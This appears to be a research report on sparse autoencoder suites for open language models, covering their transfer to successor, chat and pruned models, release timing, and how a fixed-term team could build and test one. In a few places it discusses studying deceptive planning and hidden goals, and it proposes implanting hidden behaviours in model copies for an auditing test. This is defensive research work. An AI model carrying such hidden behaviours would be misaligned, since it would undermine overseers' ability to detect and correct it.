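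Researchers could test relatively easily whether neurons can replace dictionaries for this kind of checking. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-32B* page lists an SAE with about 65,000 latents at layer 32 of the model that Cammarata audited. Researchers could label that layer's neurons and latents by the same procedure, include some fake neurons and fake latents, and compare how well the two sets of labels predict the effect of switching a unit off.

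## How long a suite lasts when its base model is replaced

Gemma Scope will work on Gemma 2 for as long as people can download both, since neither changes after release. How long the suite stays useful depends on how long researchers want to study Gemma 2 and on how well its SAEs work on other models.

### Why the weights do not carry over

An SAE multiplies each activation by its encoder matrix, so their sizes must match. Activations have 3,584 entries in Gemma 2 9B but 3,840 in Gemma 3 12B, the Gemma 3 model closest in size, so an SAE trained on the older model can't run on the newer one.

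Sometimes the old and new models have activations of the same size. *Qwen-Scope* lists 4,096 entries for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. An SAE trained on one of these models would run on the other without an error, but its output would probably be meaningless. The older model has 36 layers and the newer one has 32, so it's unclear which layers correspond. The two models probably also represent the same concepts along different directions, because a model's random starting weights help determine which direction represents which concept.

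In the earlier recipe example, the model represents recipes along (1, 0) and Italian text along (0, 1). Its successor might learn the same concepts along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The two models can still behave identically, because the successor's later layers have learned to use the new directions. But a recipe at strength 5 now gives the activation (3, 4), so the old SAE's recipe latent fires at 3 and its Italian latent at 4, even though the text contains no Italian. If TopK allows only one active latent, the SAE keeps the Italian one and leaves a squared error of 9 out of 25.

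The problem should be smaller when developers make a new version by changing an existing model. Fine-tuning for chat, for example, starts from the pretrained model's weights, so most directions should change little.

### Release dates and lags

In this table, the lag is the time from a model's release to its suite's release. The last column shows how long the suite covered the newest generation. Intervals are in whole months because some releases are dated only by month.

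| Base model | Model released | Suite released | Lag | Next version released | Time covering the newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | August 2024 | 2 months | March 2025 | 7 months |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | October 2024 | 3 months | April 2025 (Llama 4) | 6 months |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months | 2 April 2026 | 4 months |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 30 April 2026 | 12 months | 16 February 2026 | None |
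| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 24 February 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 2 months | 16 April 2026 | None |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 24 February 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 2 months | 22 April 2026 | None |
| Qwen3.5 2B and 9B | 2 March 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 2 months | None at these sizes by 22 April 2026 | Not known |

The release months for Gemma 2 and 3 come from Wikipedia's *Gemma (language model)*, and the date for Gemma 4 comes from Seroter's *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (2026). Qwen (2026) lists the dates for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 in its code repository, and GMT8 Press gives Qwen-Scope's release date. The table uses Llama 4 rather than Llama 3.2, which Meta released a month before Llama Scope appeared, because Llama 3.2 added small text models and vision models but didn't replace the 8B text model.

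The Qwen team released Qwen3.6 versions of the two largest Qwen3.5 models in Qwen-Scope 14 and 8 days before the suite appeared. But at its release, the suite covered the newest versions of the 2B and 9B models.

A suite covers the newest generation of a model family from the suite's release until the next generation comes out. Gemma 3 stayed the newest Gemma for 13 months, compared with 9 for Gemma 2, but its suite, Gemma Scope 2, covered it for a shorter time because it came out nine months after the model, compared with two months for Gemma 2's suite. If Gemma Scope 2 had also come out after two months, it would have covered the newest generation for 11 months instead of 4. Suite builders usually can't control when the next model comes out, so they can extend this period mainly by releasing the suite sooner.

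Gemma 4 followed Gemma 3. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement describes four sizes, none of which Gemma 3 had, including a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token). In late July 2026, nearly four months after the announcement, Google's list of collections on the download site Hugging Face included Gemma Scope 2 but no suite for Gemma 4. If the lag is nine months again, one would arrive in January 2027. Qwen's list at about the same time showed no separate suite for Qwen3.6. On 14 August, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). The 27B model that Qwen-Scope covers was then two versions behind, three and a half months after the suite came out.

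### What counts as obsolete

People might call a model "obsolete" because it has a successor, because researchers have stopped using it, or because it doesn't show the behaviour that safety researchers need to study. A suite that covers the newest model for four months or less may still be worth building, because a model with a successor isn't necessarily obsolete in the other two senses.

Researchers still use the older models. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B alongside Gemma 3 1B in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026). Korznikov and colleagues ran their frozen controls on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B the same year. The October 2026 paper that used SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B appeared 28 months after that model's release and 19 months after its successor's. The Qwen team tested its toxicity classifier on two Qwen3 models, although its suite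 also covers Qwen3.5.

This evidence shows that researchers still use older base models, but not how much they use them compared with newer ones. The suites may be part of the reason. Borobia and colleagues describe Gemma 2 2B as an "anchor for replication with available official SAEs", so they chose the model partly because Gemma Scope exists. A good suite can keep its base model in use for research long after most other users have moved on. This helps if the model still suits the research, but it can also lead people to study a model mainly because the tools are available.

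Older models work for many research questions. A researcher who wants to know whether SAEs absorb general features into specific ones, or whether two random seeds give the same latents, doesn't need an especially capable model. Using the same models as earlier papers makes the results easier to compare, and small models run on cheap hardware. Researchers can also train the behaviour they want to study into an older model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B.

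Older models may lack the behaviour that safety researchers care about, which is an argument against relying on them. The open problems that McDougall and colleagues list for the second Gemma suite include unfaithful chains of thought (written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer), deceptive planning and hidden goals. Lieberum and colleagues' list for the first suite had none of these three, but it included the more general question of what happens when a model uses a chain of thought. McDougall and colleagues note that Gemma 3 is more advanced, but they connect the study of "more complex and potentially harmful behaviors" with analysing circuits across several layers, and they don't say that Gemma 2 is too old for such work. Training a missing behaviour into an older model solves the problem only partly, because a trained-in behaviour may work differently from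 one that arises by itself.

The studies of planning in Qwen-3 and of agent memory in Gemma 3 support the view that capability matters, since the smaller models lacked some of what the larger ones showed. But both studies compared models of different sizes within one generation, so they are evidence about size, not age. A large older model could be a better subject than a small new one. Gemma Scope covers only three layers of Gemma 2 27B, while Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of Gemma 3 27B, and for some research the added layers may be a bigger improvement than the newer generation.

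Whether a base model is too old depends on the research question. A better SAE won't help if the model doesn't show the behaviour being studied, and a researcher can check this before using a suite just by running the model.

### From pretrained models to chat models

Most released SAEs were trained on pretrained models, but most people use chat models, so whether an SAE transfers from one to the other matters even before a successor model appears. Kissane and others published a post in 2024 titled *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, where "base" means pretrained. Lieberum and colleagues cite it as evidence that an SAE trained on a pretrained model also reconstructs the activations of the chat model derived from it.

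In their own test, Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 answers, then reconstructed its activations both with SAEs trained on the pretrained model and with SAEs trained on the chat model. The pretrained SAEs raised the model's prediction loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but they left a larger fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already had, and adds a few chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token. If one such new feature accounts for 5% of the variance in the activations and has no effect on the next token, an SAE that misses it will have an FVU 0.05 higher but the same delta loss. This would explain the results, but it also means a low delta loss doesn't show that the pretrained SAE found everything of interest. For example,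 a feature that tracks what kind of user the model is talking to might matter a lot to a safety researcher but rarely change the next token.

The pretrained SAEs may have come close to the chat SAEs partly because the chat SAEs were not very good. Neither set had been trained on real conversations, and Smith and colleagues later improved the chat SAEs by adding such training.

*Llama Scope* describes a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers ran 4,000 real conversations from a public dataset through the chat model and tested 64 SAEs trained on the pretrained model, two for the residual stream at each layer. Delta loss and L0 did not increase significantly except at the last layer, where the SAEs did not transfer well. The researchers did not investigate why. Last-layer activations lead almost directly to the choice of the next token, so fine-tuning may change them more than activations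 in earlier layers.

At layer 15, the wider SAE raised prediction loss by 0.090 on the chat model, compared with 0.162 on the pretrained model. The researchers think predictions on the chat data are less sensitive to errors in the activations. They don't claim that the SAE fits the chat model better than the model it was trained on, and such a result would be surprising. Running the pretrained model on the same conversations would show how much of the difference comes from the text rather than the model.

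McDougall and colleagues relied on this transfer when they started each chat SAE in Gemma Scope 2 from the finished pretrained one. They say that this speeds up training and keeps L0 stable. Each latent in the chat SAE also began as a particular latent in the pretrained one, so researchers can compare the two directly to study what chat training changed. Their evaluation section doesn't show how much the extra training improved reconstruction, so it is hard to say whether the unchanged SAEs would have been good enough.

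A latent's label may transfer to a fine-tuned model less well than the SAE's reconstruction does. In Chopra's experiments, fine-tuning changed the latents much more than the activations, although the SAE's thresholds could explain much of that difference. Still, anyone using a single latent as a detector would need to recheck it after fine-tuning, even if the overall FVU has barely changed.

### Longer texts

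Newer models also process longer texts. The Gemma 4 announcement gives limits of 128,000 tokens for the small models and up to 256,000 for the large ones, while the Llama Scope SAEs were trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. The 12% increase in error on longer documents, mentioned earlier, was measured on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens each. The Shanghai group reports that the decline levels off at around that length, but the test ended there, so it can't show what happens on longer texts. An agent working on a long task can produce a transcript many times that length. Anyone using an older suite on such transcripts should first measure reconstruction error at the length they need.

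### Pruned models

Companies often shrink a model before using it, for instance by pruning, which sets some of its weights to zero. Borobia and colleagues tested whether official Gemma Scope SAEs still work after two kinds of pruning, magnitude pruning and Wanda. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also considers how large each weight's input usually is, so it can keep small weights that have large inputs.

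The table shows results for one layer of each model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 64 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 64 on average (geometric mean).

| Model and weights removed | FVU of the official SAE | L0 | Perplexity of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, none | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| 30%, Wanda | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
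| 30%, magnitude | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
| 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 | Over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B, none | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| 30%, Wanda | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
| 30%, magnitude | 0.369 | 52.9 | 2,359 |
| 50%, Wanda | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
| 50%, magnitude | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

At 50% pruning with Wanda, Gemma 3 1B has a perplexity of 34,020, so it can hardly predict text. The SAE still reconstructs its activations with an FVU of 0.024, which Borobia and colleagues describe as remarkable. They conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using existing SAEs, at least up to moderate levels of pruning, but reconstructing the activations of a broken model is of little use. Heap and colleagues similarly found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of randomised models about as well as those of trained ones.

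Of two versions of Gemma 3 with 30% of their weights removed, the SAE fits the one pruned with Wanda better (FVU of 0.016 against 0.024), even though that version predicts text worse (822 against 333).

The best evidence for transfer comes from Gemma 2 2B with 30% of its weights removed by Wanda. FVU rose by only 6% and perplexity by 19%, so neither the SAE nor the model changed much. There is some doubt about this result because the unpruned model's perplexity is strangely high, which Borobia and colleagues suspect is due to a mismatch in the length of the test texts.

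They also trained new SAEs on the original and pruned models and compared the latents. When Wanda pruned 30% of the weights, 67% of latents for Gemma 3 1B and 79% for Gemma 2 2B had a close match in the pruned model's SAE. Yet when they trained two SAEs on the same model from different random seeds, fewer than 4% of latents matched. Their explanation is that pruning preserves most features, especially rare ones. When magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth.

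A shared random seed could explain much of the high match rates. The compared SAEs appear to have started from the same seed, and so from the same random directions. A latent that rarely fires gets few updates during training, so it may have stayed close to its starting point in both SAEs. The two copies would then match even if neither had learned a feature. Measuring how far each latent moved during training would help distinguish matches due to the shared seed from matches due to learning the same feature. Until someone does that, the high match rates are weak evidence that a retrained suite would keep the latents of the old one.

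### From one generation to the next

In all of these tests, the second model came from the first by fine-tuning or pruning. They provide little evidence about a successor trained from scratch, where the rotated recipe example suggests that an old SAE would fail. But developers don't always train a new version from scratch. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba describes its largest Qwen3.8 model as built from Qwen3.5, and eWeek says that Qwen3.8-27B has the same architectural foundation as Qwen3.5.

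The Qwen-Scope SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B would also run on Qwen3.8-27B, because both models have 64 layers and activations with 5,120 entries. Researchers could therefore test how well the SAEs work on the newer model without training anything, by passing the same text through both models and comparing the SAEs' FVU and delta loss. They should also check whether individual latents still fire on the same words, because the SAEs could reconstruct activations well even if the latents' labels no longer applied. As a control, they could apply each SAE to the wrong layer of the older model and measure how much worse it does.

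If Alibaba made the 27B model by training Qwen3.5-27B further, much of the suite might still work despite the two-version gap. If it trained the model from scratch, the SAEs would probably fail even though the sizes match. Either way, transfer may become harder with the next generation. The product-launch site hunted.space (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as an early look at Qwen4, with a new architecture.

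### Community SAEs for later Qwen models

While the large suites lag behind new models, individual developers have published their own SAEs. The table compares three of these with the Qwen-Scope SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B. Alibaba Cloud gives the number of training tokens for Qwen-Scope.

| | Qwen-Scope, Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-9B SAE | Qwen3.5-4B SAE | Qwen3.8-27B-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers covered | All 64 | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 | All 64 |
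| Site | Residual stream | MLP output | Residual stream | Layer outputs |
| Width | 80K | 16K | 41K | 41K |
| L0 | 50 and 100 | Not stated | 128 | 50 |
| Training tokens | 500 million | About 50 million | 200 million | 110 million |
| Training text | Qwen's pretraining text | Not stated | Educational web pages | Code |
| Reconstruction | Not reported | Not stated | About 87% of variance explained | FVU of 0.06 to 0.23 |

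An SAE for Qwen3.5-9B came out in March 2026, the same month as the model, according to the model card *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*. The 4B SAE described in that card was public by mid-April, before Qwen-Scope, and covers a model size that Qwen-Scope leaves out. Its developer trained it on a single GPU. A usable SAE for one layer can therefore follow a new model within weeks.

One layer is enough for some purposes, but choosing it in advance is risky. The developer of the 4B SAE picked layer 18 and later found that the difference between correct and incorrect maths answers was clearest at layer 13. With a full suite, the developer could have switched layers without extra training. The card also lists 25 "reasoning" latents that fire on words such as "however" and "therefore". Strengthening the top five lowered accuracy on maths problems by 8 percentage points, or four of 50 questions.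 The developer concluded that these latents represent the rhetoric of reasoning, not the computation, which agrees with what Ma and colleagues found in Gemma.

*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is the closest to a full replacement, because it covers every layer of a model newer than any in Qwen-Scope. But its developer built it for a narrower purpose, to help train a small model that predicts the large model's next tokens when writing code. The large model accepts or rejects these predictions, which saves time. Hiding the 1,000 latents most useful for code reduced the rate of accepted predictions by 18.3%, while hiding random latents made almost no difference.

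The SAEs' training text limits what else people can use them for. All of it was code or related to coding, so the SAEs had little chance to learn latents for refusals, deception or most other subjects that safety researchers care about. The developer's own results show signs of this narrowing. On text that the model writes while thinking, the SAEs had a loss of 8.5% on the developer's measure after the first 50 million training tokens, and 16% after 60 million more. A safety researcher studying Qwen3.8-27B could start with these SAEs, but would have to test them on conversations first and might well need to train them further.

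## Defining completion for a team with an end date

Individual developers can publish SAEs for a new model within weeks, but testing a whole suite thoroughly, documenting it and supporting its users is harder for them. One proposed way to organise such work is the focused research organisation (FRO), a team funded for a fixed term to build one public good for science, such as a tool or a dataset. In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) asked the US government to create 16 FROs, each with $25–75 million over five to seven years. They argued that universities discourage teamwork by rewarding individual credit, while companies encourage it but have little reason to give the results away.

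Under their plan, an FRO has an end point set in advance, works to quantitative metrics or concrete design goals, and gets a second term only in exceptional cases. The Entrepreneurs Network's *A New Model for Science* also lists quantifiable technical milestones among the defining features of an FRO. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mid-Scale Science* contrasts defined deliverables with a "theme or set of questions".

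A suite of SAEs is a good fit for an FRO in some ways, because it has a parts list, needs a lot of engineering and is most useful if anyone can download it. But Marblestone and Gamick, who founded the nonprofit Convergent Research in 2021 to launch FROs, write in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that they look for problems no existing kind of organisation could solve. SAE suites meet this criterion less well, since Google DeepMind and Alibaba have already built them for their own models, and the Shanghai group built one for Meta's. An FRO would have to add something, such as suites for models whose developers build none, or quality tests by people who didn't train the SAEs.

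### How many people a suite needs

Marblestone and Gamick planned for each FRO to have 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20–50 million and three to seven years. The two Gemma suites seem to have needed fewer people. The first had ten authors, and Lieberum and colleagues describe how they divided the work. Tom Lieberum and Vikrant Varma designed the training code, Senthooran Rajamanoharan led the training, and Arthur Conmy led the release and trained the transcoders and chat SAEs.

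The second suite was several times larger but had only six authors. McDougall and colleagues credit Callum McDougall with leading "the bulk of this project", including the report, the release and the interpretability tests, using code adapted from the first suite. Neither report lists the hours worked. McDougall also had Google's hardware and advice from the earlier team, and Neuronpedia's staff helped with the demonstrations. Even so, a single suite built on existing code looks too small for a typical FRO, which would need a broader task, such as covering several model families.

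Once the activations are on disk, the single-layer SAEs can train in parallel. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than a gibibyte of activations per second to train one SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed, so they had several training jobs share servers. If one job crashed and fell behind, the servers could supply the batches it had missed.

They also rescaled the activations at each site to the same average squared length. Raw lengths vary by orders of magnitude between layers, so without rescaling, a sparsity penalty that worked at one layer might be useless at another. Rescaling let engineers reuse most settings throughout the model. Training multi-layer dictionaries is harder to split into separate jobs because it requires activations from several layers at once and, in Gemma Scope 2, finished single-layer dictionaries to start from.

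Other decisions need research judgement:

- **Sites.** SAEs on the residual stream are enough for many steering experiments, but tracing circuits through MLPs calls for transcoders.
- **Width.** Lieberum and colleagues suspected that wide SAEs use some of their extra latents for combinations of common features, and said it was unclear whether this helps or harms practical tasks.
- **L0.** The right value depends on how many features the model uses at once, which nobody can observe.
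- **Training text.** SAEs trained only on code or web pages may lack latents for conversations.
- **When to stop.** Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for their narrowest SAEs and 16 billion for their widest, while the Qwen team used 500 million for SAEs of intermediate width. Reconstruction error is a poor guide here because most of the improvement can come early in training.

Changing one of these decisions late can mean retraining most of the suite, so it helps to try the options on a few layers first. Small trials take little compute. In *Aligned Training*, training one SAE on 50 million tokens took about 13 minutes on a single H100 GPU for models of up to about 2 billion parameters.

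### Five acceptance tests

Someone should judge the work of a team with an end date before the team disbands, so that it can still fix any problems. A permanent laboratory doesn't have this difficulty. The table compares five possible tests of completion.

| Test | What it measures | How a team could pass without producing value | Can anyone judge it before the team disbands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and reconstruction | Whether every promised SAE exists and rebuilds activations accurately | Raise L0 or width until the error is low enough | Yes, within days |
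| Margin over random controls | How much the SAEs gain from learning their directions and activation patterns | Train the controls badly | Yes, with extra GPU time |
| Downstream tasks with strong baselines | Whether the suite beats simpler methods on named tasks | Tune the SAEs to those tasks and neglect the baselines | Yes, if the tasks are ready |
| Adoption after a set time | Whether outsiders use the suite | Count downloads, or papers that only study the suite's faults | Only if the team releases early in its term |
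| Repeatable pipeline | Whether others can build a suite for a new model at a stated time and cost | Deliver a cheap pipeline that makes poor SAEs | Yes, if a suitable model comes out in time |

Coverage and reconstruction are the easiest criteria to put in a contract, but a pass mark can be too low to mean much. A requirement of 75% explained variance would have accepted the soft-frozen decoder in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, even though its directions had to stay close to random ones. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and others on the DeepMind team write that they made "significant tactical errors" in 2024. They think they would have progressed much faster if they had judged SAEs by performance on practical tasks instead of by the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction. They could tell when reconstruction error fell, but didn't know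 how low it needed to be or what an SAE with that error could do.

Korznikov and colleagues offer a short protocol for random controls. The controls must train on the same data with the same settings as the real SAE, with several random seeds if possible. For the frozen decoder, the random directions should follow the covariance of the activations, so they point more often where the activations vary a lot. These rules make it harder to pass by training a weak control. A contract could require the SAE to beat the controls by a separate margin on each metric. Passing would show that training achieved something, but not that anyone needs the result.

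A panel of downstream tasks comes closest to measuring practical value, but it is also the test a suite is most likely to fail. Linear probes have done better at classification, and prompting has done better at steering, so a team that promised to beat both would be taking a large risk. If the contract only asked the suite to come close, passing would give users no reason to prefer it. Naming the tasks beforehand is also risky. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind post, points out that the more researchers optimise for a substitute task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. Outsiders could reduce this risk by keeping the tasks secret until delivery and tuning the baselines themselves.

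Adoption is closer to what FRO founders mean by success. Marblestone and Gamick say any new tool needs an active userbase, and they describe true success as a "scaled revolution" across a field, though they don't expect mainstream adoption within an FRO's lifetime. Researchers can go on using a suite for years, so an assessment on the team's last day would miss much of that use. A funder could pay independent reviewers to assess adoption two years later, counting only studies that compared the suite with a simpler method. The team would have disbanded by then, so the review could inform the next grant but not improve this suite.

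The pipeline test addresses the problem that most suites cover the newest model only briefly. It also fits the original FRO plan well, since Rodriques and Marblestone wanted FROs to make later work cheaper, faster or more reliable. However, each new model may require changes to the code. For Gemma Scope, János Kramár wrote Mishax, a library that adapts the team's code to the newest Gemma models, and DeepMind made it public. A fair test would use engineers who didn't write the pipeline and a model released after the team stopped changing the pipeline.

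### Cheaper ways to cover a new model

Whether a pipeline can meet a tight budget depends partly on how many dictionaries it has to train. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, reduce that number by letting similar layers share one. They measure the average angle between residual stream activations at different layers, group the layers with the smallest angles, and train one SAE per group on activations from all its layers. If $A$ is the cost of running the language model over the training text and $T$ is the cost of training one SAE, the share of computation saved by using $G$ groups for $L$ layers is

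$$1-\frac{A+GT}{A+LT}.$$

Suppose $A$ is 2 and $T$ is 1. Training 12 SAEs takes 14 units of compute and training 6 takes 8, which is 43% less. The saving is below half because the language model still has to process the text.

The measured savings were 42.5%, 53.3% and 53.7% on Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. FVU rose by about 0.015, and interpretability scores hardly changed. Ghilardi and colleagues also tried spending the same computation on a smaller SAE for every layer, which gave a higher FVU on all three models. They didn't test larger models, and the last layer always needed its own SAE.

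Draye and colleagues made it practical to train CLTs on a single machine. With their CLT-Forge library, training the CLT for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The library divides the latents among the GPUs. Once few enough latents are active, it also looks up only their decoder directions instead of multiplying by the whole decoder matrix.

The library can also store activations in 8-bit form and compress them. Draye and colleagues say this reduced the stored data from about 20 TB to about 4 TB, but the largest reduction they measured, a factor of 3.6, would leave 5.6 TB. The lower precision introduced a 12.5% reconstruction error, separate from the CLT's own error. A team should check how this affects the latents before it trains a whole suite on compressed activations. The library's CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explained roughly 70 to 80% of the variance.

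A third approach keeps the old SAE and translates the new model's activations. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, learned a shared space for activations from four models and trained a single SAE there. They then froze everything and connected a fifth model, OLMo-2 7B, by fitting one linear map into the space and another out of it. Fitting these maps well took only about 10,000 matching text positions. On the same text, about 24 of the 32 latents active for OLMo were also active for any given original model, as much overlap as the originals had with one another.

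The method works only for compatible models. Kim and colleagues screened candidates by checking how often they could match activations for the same text across two models. Candidates scored either above 90% or below 5%, and the researchers kept only those above 90%. Mapping OLMo's activations into the shared space and back also lost about a quarter of their variance. Kim and colleagues think this is because OLMo's activations have 4,096 entries and the shared space has only 3,072.

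Safety researchers have a further reason for caution, because fitting pulls the new model's activations towards the average of the older models' and so could remove what is new about the model, such as a behaviour the older ones lacked. Translation could still give a quick first look at a new model while its own suite is being trained.

### An illustrative specification

The specification below is an illustration with invented thresholds, for a chat model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

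The deliverable is 64 residual stream SAEs, two per layer, one with an L0 of 50 and the other with an L0 of 100. Each has a width of 131,072 and trains on 500 million tokens of public text, half of it conversations in which the model itself wrote the answers.

The team completes a pilot on four layers by month 6, makes no changes to the pipeline after month 15, and delivers the suite by month 18. The project ends in month 24.

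**Test text.** 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and 100 documents of 32,000 tokens, none of them from the training text.

| Condition | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All 64 SAEs load with public code, and every file gives the correct model, layer and L0 | Any SAE is missing or mislabelled |
| Reconstruction | On at least 30 layers, FVU is at most 0.40 at the lower L0 and 0.30 at the higher, and is no more than a fifth higher on the long documents | Three or more layers miss a limit |
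| Random controls | At four layers, the SAE beats every control by at least 0.05 in explained variance and 0.03 in probing with five latents, averaged over three seeds | The SAE misses either margin at any of the four layers |
| Hidden behaviours | An auditing agent succeeds at least 10 percentage points more often with the suite than with the best other tools alone, with no more false alarms | A smaller gain, or more false alarms |
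| Pipeline | Two outside engineers build a suite for a newer model that meets the coverage and reconstruction conditions, within 30 days and 1,500 A100 GPU-hours | They exceed either limit or need the team's help |
| Handover | Another organisation agrees in writing to host the files and code for five years | No agreement by month 24 |

For the hidden behaviours, outsiders would train 20 altered copies of the model and five harmless ones, and keep the details secret. The agent would investigate each copy 16 times with the suite and 16 times without. That gives 320 attempts on altered copies in each condition, so chance would typically shift the difference in success rates by about 4 percentage points, or more if attempts on the same copy tend to succeed or fail together. A gain of less than about 10 points would therefore be too small to trust.

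The control margins are modest. Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, would have met them, since it beat its best control by 0.067 in explained variance and 0.052 in probing. Based on the AuditBench results, Goodfire's single-layer SAE would almost certainly have failed the hidden-behaviour condition.

The specification therefore needs a decision point at month 6. The team would run the hidden-behaviour test on the pilot SAEs and stop if they showed no sign of helping. It would also use the pilot to revise the reconstruction limits before the main training starts. Many FRO proposals originally copied the fixed, quantitative goals in contracts from DARPA, the US defence research agency, but the right milestones proved hard to predict years ahead. Marblestone and Gamick now recommend a stable overall aim, intermediate goals that can change, and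 points at which the team may abandon the project.

Training takes surprisingly little compute. Korznikov and colleagues used 12 A100 GPU-hours per SAE in experiments that included SAEs of this width for a model of the same shape (Llama 3 8B). At that rate, the 64 SAEs would take 768 GPU-hours, and the 44 additional runs for controls and extra seeds at four layers would take 528. The total of 1,296 GPU-hours is about a week on eight GPUs, not counting failed runs or the auditing test. Training each SAE on 8 billion tokens, as Lieberum and colleagues mostly did, would increase the compute for the 64 SAEs sixteenfold, to about 12,300 GPU-hours.

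### Whether to fund a suite

Supporters of public funding can cite the builders of these suites. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the high cost of a comprehensive suite limits research outside industry, and McDougall and colleagues still called such suites costly compared with probes and steering vectors. Few academic groups could repeat Gemma Scope 2, which involved storing 110 petabytes of data. Even a group with enough GPUs may struggle to find engineers who will spend years on documentation and support, because that work earns little academic credit.

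Funding for this kind of team may also be available. The US National Science Foundation has announced Tech Labs, a programme of independent laboratories worth up to $1 billion, according to FAS's *Team Science needs Teamwork*. NSF planned to make the first awards in fiscal year 2026. AIP reports on a related proposal for 25 "X-Labs" for AI in science, each with $10–50 million a year for seven years. Neither is specifically for interpretability, but Marblestone and Gamick list controlling AI systems among the problems they are considering FROs for.

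The low cost of the illustrative suite weakens part of this argument. A university group could probably afford a modest suite for an 8B model, and CLT-Forge came mainly from academic institutions, with public and philanthropic support. An expensive project would therefore need a case for its larger models, wider coverage or better testing, and there is little evidence that these make a suite more useful.

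The same ten engineers could also follow Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and adding complexity only after these have failed. They might then build probes for known kinds of misuse or audit new models before release. Although the Google DeepMind team had already lowered the priority of SAE research, it wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it hoped the suite would be useful to others.

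Unlike probes, a suite can suggest concepts that nobody has named. Shared tooling is safer to build than either, because code that collects and stores activations efficiently is useful for probes, SAEs and natural language autoencoders, and would remain useful if one of these methods failed.

A funder can spend some money before settling the argument. Marblestone and Gamick want teams to be able to start with just enough funding to find out whether a full FRO is practical. For SAEs, most of that first step needs no new suite. Gemma Scope 2 already covers every layer of Gemma 3 27B, so a small group could train hidden behaviours into copies of that model and run the auditing test now. If the suite doesn't help the agent in that test, a funder would need a strong reason to expect more from the next suite.
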